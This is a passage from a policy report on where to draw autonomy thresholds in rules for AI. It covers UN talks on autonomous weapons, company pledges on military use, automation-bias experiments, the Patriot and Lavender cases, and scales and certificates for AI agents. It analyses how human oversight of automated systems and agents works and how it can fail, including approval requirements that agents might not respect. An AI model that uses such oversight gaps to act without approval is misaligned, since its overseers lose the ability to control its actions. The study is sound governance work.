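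The regulations require "control and human judgment" so that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists what this meant in the draft at that time:

- A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon.
- Commanders would limit the types of target, the time and area of operation, the scale of use and the number of engagements.
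- Only a person could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.
- People would be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Most of these points are easier to check than an automation level, and some can be written as numbers. But delegates reworked the paragraph afterwards, so the list is a useful model for drafters, not agreed text. France later said the final report lacked, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human control and judgment.

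Human Rights Watch had also asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye and the United States used the phrase "control and human judgment", which attaches it only to "judgment". A government could argue, though the argument is strained, that this wording lets software do the controlling while a person supplies judgment somewhere else. Italy said that people can exercise the control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye denied that the text requires constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

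On 3 September, in den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" in another paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He therefore deleted the paragraph, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

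Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes further cuts. The final text omits design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It refers only to compliance with humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

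The loss of "traceable" may matter most for enforcement, because a weapon that records who approved what could help to prove a breach. The elements also omit "design and development", which leaves states free to build and store weapons that they could not lawfully use.

### Four positions and a two-year mandate

Governments praised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week but disagreed about what should come next. Their statements appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

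Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. A requirement for human control would then have no common threshold.

The United States wanted the experts to continue their work for several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It called for more work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The second subject is a gap because a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, and the review that approved the old version may be of little use in judging the new one.

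In a short statement, China supported developing rules within the CCW and said it hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not call for a binding treaty.

Austria wanted negotiations on a treaty. It said the result fell well below its expectations, objected that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that more discussion would not settle the open questions. Switzerland and South Africa also wanted to move on to negotiations. France was willing to negotiate but would accept another mandate that could win consensus.

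A majority of CCW members supported negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 members in favour. By the end of the September session, 70 of the 128 members were in favour, along with six states outside the treaty. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block negotiations.

The members met again from 16 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch, 2026). On 21 November, the members instead agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The same report, citing the Swiss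 broadcaster RTS, named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.

The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text was "still open", Anews reported. The Red Cross committee called the decision a missed opportunity. The committee wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The threshold would then depend on two properties, neither of which requires grading a weapon's autonomy. "Directly targets people" is easier to apply, because a weapon's sensors and target profiles show what it is set to detect. Parties would have to agree on how much uncertainty makes a weapon "unpredictable".

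### One weapon under six texts

Consider an invented drone that searches an area for two hours, picks out an enemy radar by its signal and dives into it. Its operator can call it off by radio but does not approve the target. The texts treat it very differently:

| Text | How it treats the drone |
|---|---|
| Britain's former definition | Not autonomous, because it does not understand intent |
| China's criteria | Acceptable if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, because the operator can stop it |
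| France's two categories | Partially autonomous, so regulated but not banned |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, so it needs senior approval |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule | Forbidden unless states have agreed an exception |
| UN elements | Autonomous, but lawful if its use complies with humanitarian law |

Governments that proposed a ban on autonomous weapons defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover the drone. The texts with a broad definition regulate the drone or subject it to review. Only the scholars' rule defines autonomous weapons broadly and also bans them, and no government has adopted it.

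This pattern probably exists because a government that agrees to ban a class of weapons wants to know that its own are outside the class, and it can accept a wide class more easily when the consequence is paperwork. A drafter can use this by keeping the definition and the prohibition in separate articles. The definition can be broad and functional, so that parties must declare and review every system that selects its own targets. The prohibition can then cover a smaller group, such as systems that select people as targets without prior approval. Disagreement about the prohibition would not narrow the definition.

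### Two company pledges

AI companies have had to choose thresholds too, because the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) wants to use their models. In February 2026, it insisted that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, allow any lawful use. In a public statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which he described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

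Anthropic's wording uses the verbs of the functional definition, but the word "entirely" moves the threshold towards the top of the scale. A weapon that selects its own targets while an officer has five seconds to veto each shot is autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but it may not be *fully* autonomous under Anthropic's wording, because an officer is still on the loop. Amodei also supported partially autonomous weapons, so his position resembles France's split.

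He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist, but he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. The pledge therefore also depends on a reliability threshold, which the statement did not specify. The department rejected these limits and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

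OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at the end of the same month. It told the public that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published is narrower, forbidding use of the system to direct such weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Like the UN elements, this clause uses no scale and relies on other rules, so its effect depends on how much those rules require. Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, allows autonomous weapons that pass its review. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack. The department could argue that its policy does not require human control in a particular case, and the contractual limit would then not apply.

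OpenAI's clause is stronger in two other respects. The contract cites the January 2023 edition of the directive by date, and OpenAI maintained that a later change in policy would not loosen the limit. OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, not to install them on weapons. A drone that has to work when the enemy jams its radio cannot depend on a model in a data centre, so this restriction rules out some autonomous weapons whatever the contract's definitions mean. The restriction still allows a model in the data centre to prepare a list of targets and send it to the drones before they take off.

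## Specifying what the human must be able to do

Suppose a program proposes targets and two officers approve one each. The first officer watches ten minutes of drone video, asks a nearby unit what it can see, and presses the button. The second presses it after two seconds because the last two hundred proposals looked fine. Both decisions are at level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale because the machine waited for a person's consent, regardless of how carefully that person considered the target.

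A clause that requires "human approval" does not distinguish between the two officers, for the same reason. To require the first officer's conduct, a drafter has to specify what the person must be able to do. Experiments and accident inquiries give some guidance on which abilities to require.

### Experiments on people who check machines

*Automation bias* is a tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A person may follow its wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

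The widest evidence comes from the 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubt its relevance to complex work. The analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and compared that ranking with a ranking of how well people performed. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings agree completely, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated.

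| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore improved performance when the machine worked and worsened it when the machine broke down. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared machines that analyse information with machines that also choose an action. The correlation with automation was +0.68 for performance in normal operation and −0.90 for performance during a breakdown, although the second figure is shaky because few of the six experiments measured a breakdown. If it is roughly right, an officer who receives facts and picks a target stays more alert than one who approves a target the machine has picked, as happens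 under prior approval. But an officer reviewing targets faces a machine that keeps working and is sometimes wrong, which is harder to notice than a total breakdown.

Two more recent experiments tested that situation directly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked each of 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer.

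A moderate background in AI seems to make people easiest to sway. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. Some of these changes were improvements. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

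In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When only the trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

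The cadets also took account of how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train reviewers, but the experiment can't show that training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, they took part three years after the public did, and military academies don't admit people at random.

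The test conditions were also easier than those in most real work. Participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas a targeting program usually shows its proposal first. They also judged only ten aircraft, rather than several hundred in a night. The figures of 8% and 18% may well be too low for a tired reviewer.

Over-trust was one problem, but in about 45% of trials, both groups kept their own answer when the AI's advice was right. Kahn and colleagues could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, so the figure is hard to interpret. They also cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

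Human control can improve performance when the person keeps a real part of the job. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots whose computer did everything, and it recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot. Faster responses suggest that a pilot is still paying attention, but they don't prove that the pilot would catch a wrongly identified target.

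Evidence is mixed on whether people who only supervise automation keep watching it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road among drivers supervising partial automation, but that findings across the literature conflict. A drafter should not assume that a supervisor with a veto is watching.

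### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how it happened:

1. The battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an *anti-radiation missile*, a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.
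2. The battery sent the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power fault that its crew did not know about.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

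If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew complied with their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. (The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but by this it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the machine acted alone.)

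A second Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war, of which nine destroyed enemy missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft.

Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training never covered this. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.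 Hawley puts most of the blame on designers, trainers and commanders, which seems fair, since the crews did what the Army had taught them. Hawley also argues that uncritical agreement with a machine is not effective human control.

A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the machine is wrong when it reports a threat, and two of the 11 engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the 30 days of fighting. Two mistaken shootings in that many flights is about one in 20,000, which makes the machine seem almost never wrong and helps to explain the misplaced trust. A clause that entitles reviewers to know a system's error rate should therefore specify the share of its proposals that are wrong.

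### Lavender in Gaza

The second case involves many decisions instead of one. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes one source as saying that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to check that it was male. A source quoted by Common Dreams as "B." spoke of "just a few seconds".

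The Israeli military disputes the account of human involvement. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the report was probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, and they think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

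Nobody outside the Israeli military can settle this from public evidence, but the military's answer and the sources' account could both be true. If a program's output has no effect until a person approves it, the program is advisory and the person makes the decision, even if they take only 20 seconds. Under a clause that required only human approval, Israel could claim compliance without denying the sources' account.

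The content of the check matters at least as much as its length. At the 10% error rate reported in the Inquirer column, an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour, of which 18 would be wrong. Checking that the target is male would catch the program's mistakes about women, but not a man wrongly marked as a militant, even if the officer spent an extra minute on it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when a commander set the program's confidence threshold. A clause about approving individual targets would not cover that decision unless it also named the person who may set the threshold.

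### A time budget

Simple arithmetic shows whether a promised review is possible:

**time per decision (in seconds) = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ decisions per hour**

Two reviewers who split 600 proposals an hour have 2 × 3,600 ÷ 600 = 12 seconds for each one. If both must look at every proposal, they have six seconds. If they split the proposals but each takes a 15-minute break in the hour, they have nine. These are averages, and proposals can come in bursts. If 100 of the 600 arrive in one minute and need an answer within it, the reviewers have 1.2 seconds per proposal, even when they split them.

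The formula can also show how many reviewers a minimum review time requires. At 600 proposals an hour, a two-minute minimum would require 600 × 120 ÷ 3,600 = 20 reviewers, or would limit two reviewers to 60 proposals an hour. Either way, the rule gives up some of the staff savings or speed gained from AI. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, the staff time per target fell by 99%. Some of that saving comes from removing clerical work that isn't worth keeping, but a minimum review time protects the time needed for judgement.

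The time supervisors have to check each action depends on how many veto windows are open at once, as well as on how long each window lasts. Suppose a system announces 600 actions an hour and carries out each one after 60 seconds unless somebody stops it. Ten countdowns are then running at any moment, and two supervisors sharing them have an average of 12 seconds for each action. If a proper check takes 60 seconds, the two can check 120 actions an hour, and the other 480 go ahead without a proper check.

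Lengthening the window doesn't fix this. With a ten-minute window, 100 countdowns run at once, and the supervisors can still check only 120 actions an hour. A longer window helps with a burst of actions or when a supervisor is briefly away, but only fewer actions or more supervisors can fix a permanent shortage. The same shortage is safer under prior approval, because unchecked proposals wait.

A supervisor can't use all of a veto window. If the supervisor takes ten seconds to notice an alert, and the stop command takes five to reach the machine and work, a 60-second window leaves 45 seconds for thinking. A treaty should therefore measure the window from when the supervisor has the necessary information to the last moment a veto still works.

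The Tornado case shows the limits of the calculation. The Patriot crew had a minute for one decision, five times as long as the reviewers in the first example had, and still made the wrong one. They had no working communications link and no reason to doubt what the screen showed.

### Conditions a clause could state

Governments have so far dealt with automation bias in general terms. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a 2023 political declaration on military AI, under which they should train personnel so as to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from the Geneva expert group called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate the bias "as much as possible". Kahn and colleagues quote both passages. Neither includes a numerical standard, so a government could comply by giving its officers very little training.

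Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, takes the more useful course of starting from the psychology of reasoning and judging each level of weapons control by it. A drafter can go further and turn the findings into conditions that an engineer or an officer could check. The figures in this table are illustrations, and the right ones would differ between weapons:

| Condition | Prior approval | Veto window |
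|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | The system accepts no approval until the officer has had the file open for 60 seconds | At least 60 usable seconds, after allowing for alerts and delays |
| Information shown | The sensor record, one source independent of the program's classification, and the tested error rate per proposal | The same, from the start of the countdown |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the attack and needs no superior's consent | The supervisor can stop one action or all of them |
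| Caseload | At most 20 decisions an hour for each officer | At most two countdowns at once for each supervisor |
| Training | A test every six months that includes false proposals | The same, with false alarms and silent failures |
| Recorded refusals | The system logs every approval and refusal, with times | The system logs every veto and every action that nobody opened |

A minimum review time is the easiest condition to write and also the easiest to defeat, since an officer can let the timer run without reviewing the case. It works better with a caseload limit, which removes the reason to hurry. The caseload limit should apply to each hour rather than as a monthly average, because a quiet month could offset a night when the officer had far too many cases.

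Requiring the program to explain itself may not be enough to inform the officer. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they make people verify the output independently. The experiments suggest a stronger version, in which the officer records a judgement from the raw evidence before seeing the program's. This roughly doubles the work, so it probably suits planned strikes on buildings better than strikes on moving targets.

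An officer's authority to refuse depends partly on orders. An officer who has a "no" button may still be under pressure from a commander who asks every morning why approvals are down. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology. A clause could forbid approval quotas and penalties for refusing in good faith.

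A record of how often reviewers refuse a program's proposals is informative only when compared with the program's error rate. Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals, tests suggest that 10% are wrong, and the reviewers refuse five. Even if all five refusals were correct, about 95 wrong proposals got through. But a treaty should not set a minimum refusal rate, because reviewers could meet it by refusing at random. A high refusal rate may also mean that people are rejecting good advice, as the West Point cadets may have done.

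Training tests can measure both mistakes. For example, an examiner could mix 50 false proposals with 450 sound ones and require an officer to refuse at least 40 of the false ones and no more than 45 of the sound ones, so that neither approving everything nor refusing everything would pass. Hawley records that after the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board similarly recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on. Such tests matter more as programs improve. A research review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a reviewer who never sees a mistake in daily work needs to see some in training.

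### Fast defence and its exceptions

Military officers raise the serious objection that the ship with 50 seconds to stop eight missiles could not spend 60 seconds on each approval. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks requires a largely automatic procedure. It also judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

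The objection is correct about those situations, but it doesn't justify weaker conditions everywhere. Most targets that a program like Lavender proposes are people or buildings, and a ten-minute review wouldn't cause any deaths in the command post. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where the army deploys it and how it performs its task, and the "then" part states what human control the law requires. For the ship, the "then" part could replace the full conditions with a short veto window while the attack lasts.

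The Tornado shootdown shows why the "if" part must be worded carefully. The battery was defending itself against what looked like an incoming missile, so a loosely worded exception for fast defence would have covered the shot. The board found that the automatic procedure was poorly suited to a sky where friendly flights outnumbered the missiles Patriot engaged by about 4,000 to one. In the same report, the board praised the missile defence but recommended more control by the operators.

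A better exception would depend on the circumstances as well as the weapon. It could apply only while the crew have a working link to the wider air picture, have loaded the current identification codes, and know that no friendly or civilian aircraft should be in the area. If any of these conditions was not met, the crew would have to confirm a target from a second source before firing. In the Tornado shooting, at least the first two were not met.

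The extra check could get the crew killed if the missile is real and the link is down, and no government will sign a clause that it expects its own soldiers to disobey. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring the check only when the sky is crowded, or by making pilots follow return routes that keep them away from the batteries. The board recommended such safe return corridors, which give a crew more reason to believe that anything approaching outside a corridor is hostile.

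## Applying levels to general-purpose models and AI agents

Unlike a missile or a lane-keeping system, a *general-purpose model*, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is not built for a fixed job. It can explain a recipe, draft a contract or look for a fault in a database, depending on who deploys it and for what. Companies increasingly build these models into *AI agents*, which pursue a goal over several steps by operating other programs, called *tools*, such as a web browser or a payment system. Researchers have written several new scales for agents, but they grade different things.

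The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use. An assistant that picks its own tools but asks permission before using each one arguably meets Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's. A clause about agents therefore needs to define the term before it can set a level.

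### Three scales for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer each time, and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work on the report proceeds |
|---|---|---|
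| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice along the way |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential action |
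| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Since the model and tools are the same at every level, the developer chooses the level. This helps drafters because a rule can require a lower level without requiring a less capable model. But two details of the scheme would cause problems in a treaty. At L4, the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues admit that it may not do so reliably. They also define a "user" as whoever makes the request, which may be another AI, so the approver of an L4 agent's actions may not be a person.

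*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE driving levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5. At A.2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over. At A.3, the agent does most tasks but needs the person's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

Their profile of an agent describes its autonomy, its *efficacy* (how much it can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. Efficacy grades run from E.0 to E.5 and combine the size of the changes an agent can make with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with limited power over physical objects is at E.3, and so is one with more power that can act only through people. The profile includes some of what a single scale leaves out, but the drafter still has to decide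 which combinations to forbid.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, which grades what an agent can do (C1 to C5) separately from what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). They compare an agent to a person in an organisation who could do a task alone but must still seek approval first. The permitted levels are:

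- **A1:** the agent does a single task when a person calls on it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- **A3:** it carries out several steps under supervision.
- **A4:** it works towards a goal within set limits, and nobody supervises the individual steps.
- **A5:** it runs an operation under policies that people set beforehand.

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they could permit. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down one level at a time until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

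The labels are easy to confuse. A.3 and A3 come from different scales. L4 keeps a person as approver on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses L4 for agents that work with data and that no one supervises.

### The same coding agent on each scale

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice, and an engineer asks an AI agent to find and fix the fault in the shop's software. The agent may edit and test the code on a copy of the software without asking, but it needs the engineer's approval before it releases the new version to customers. A month later, the shop drops the approval requirement to save time.

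| Scale | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: user's role | L4 | Between L4 and L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.3 | A.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues: permitted level | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues: capability | C4 | C4 |

The agent falls between L4 and L5 on the user-role scale. The shop's engineer no longer approves anything, as an L4 user would, but can still send the agent a correction, whereas an L5 user can only watch the agent and switch it off. A company that had promised to stay below L5 could therefore say that it had kept its promise.

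The permitted level is also open to argument. A3 covers actions that a person approves, but also unapproved actions if someone can reverse them or limit their harm. Zheng and colleagues' example of a reversible action is an agent saving changes to a code archive. The shop could argue that it can restore the old version of its checkout page within minutes, so its agent remains at A3 without the engineer's approval. Restoring the code would not refund customers whom a faulty fix had overcharged in the meantime. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, A3 therefore includes both level 5 and some cases of level 7, the two levels that a ban most needs to separate.

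Capability stays at C4 because the agent has not changed. A ban on C4 agents would apply however closely the engineer supervised the work.

Efficacy is hard to grade for an agent that works in a live payment system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments that an agent can affect only through people, and physical environments. A live payment system fits none of these, because the agent changes real payments directly without touching an object. If the agent's impact is in the middle of their range, the grade could be E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which environment an assessor considers closest. They present the grades as a first guide that needs refinement, so others could fill this gap, but a treaty could not use the grades until someone had done so.

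### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues would put their levels to work in *autonomy certificates*. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer would obtain one as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, a working copy of the agent. It also supplies an *autonomy case*, a reasoned argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level.
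2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate, which other developers and other agents can read.
4. If the developer changes the agent's tools or environment, it has to renew the certificate.

A certificate is closer to a treaty limit than an SAE level is, because it sets a ceiling and someone other than the manufacturer checks it. The proposed test has a flaw, however. A tester runs the agent without help, then with approvals only, then with advice, and keeps adding help until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs to reach that success rate determines its level.

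An agent may be unable to finish a task without help because its designers made it wait for approval or because it isn't capable enough. An incompetent agent with no restraints could therefore be rated at a low autonomy level. If the levels are used to define a ban, the outside body should also test whether the agent stops when it doesn't get approval.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Safety tests may find that an L5 agent can earn money by itself and an L4 agent can't, but the two carry similar risks if the L4 agent needs only one simple approval to do the same. The certificate would show a real difference in risk only if the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse.

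### The proposed ban on fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, derive a prohibition from a scale. Their five levels depend on how much a model controls the program around it. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Level | What the model controls | Example in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | It summarises a customer's complaint |
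| Router | Which path the program takes | It sends the complaint to billing or to delivery |
| Tool call | Which existing function runs, and with what inputs | It looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | It searches orders and payments until it finds the double charge |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes a correction and runs it |

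Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products, industry surveys and earlier research, and examined how more autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. For some values, they found both benefits and harms. For example, a more autonomous agent can save its user time, but it can also make a chain of errors that takes longer to fix. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control.

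Their point about security is the best reason to draw the line at the top level. Below that level, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting strangers. An agent that writes and runs new code may open a security hole that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and they favour *semi-autonomous* agents, which people still partly control.

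They also cite a Cold War false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems. The incident is a good argument for having a person check a machine before it acts, but a weaker one for their particular threshold, since a warning system could start a war without writing any code.

The ban's scope today would depend on which of the paper's two definitions applies. In the paper's table, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. That includes the shop's coding agent, with or without the engineer's approval, and a chatbot that writes ten lines of code to draw a chart and runs them in a sealed workspace. The main text defines the forbidden systems as those that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, the chatbot would be lawful because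 the workspace is a constraint. Almost any commercial agent would also be lawful if its developer had set some limit in advance, however loose.

The ban would probably cover much of the agent industry under the table's definition, but it might cover very little under the other. A drafter could fix this by listing the constraints that count, such as a workspace with no internet connection. But neither definition covers a multi-step agent that can transfer money or open a dam's gates with functions a programmer wrote for it, because the scale measures how unpredictable an agent's methods are, not how much harm it can do.

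Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on whether autonomy and risk rise together. The company had its model Claude rate nearly a million *tool calls*, which are single uses of a tool by an agent, from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and then averaged the scores for similar actions. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending people meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. The scores are an AI's rough judgements, and some of the actions may have been simulated. They also compare different actions, so they don't refute Mitchell and colleagues' claim that the same agent becomes riskier as it gains autonomy. But they suggest that a limit on autonomy alone would block many harmless meeting reminders and allow some dangerous work with chemicals.

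Others who have considered "full autonomy" in agents mean different things by it:

| Source | What makes an agent fully autonomous | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | It writes and runs its own code beyond set constraints | Nobody should develop it |
| Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* | It can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight | Nobody should allow it |
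| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | It does every task without oversight or control | Undesirable unless its effects are contained, its abilities limited and its aims sound |
| Feng and colleagues | Its user can only watch it or switch it off | Sometimes justified, for example in a closed environment |

The definition used by Adewumi and colleagues resembles France's category of weapons that set their own objectives. A ban based on this definition would allow the shop's agent, because an engineer gave the agent its objective. Two governments could therefore both promise to ban "fully autonomous AI" and disagree about whether the ban covers an ordinary coding assistant.

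### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

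Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. An engineer who types "find out why this training run is slow" and then checks the result could be supervising work at AL4. Leading work doesn't mean that Claude directs Anthropic's staff or chooses what the company researches.

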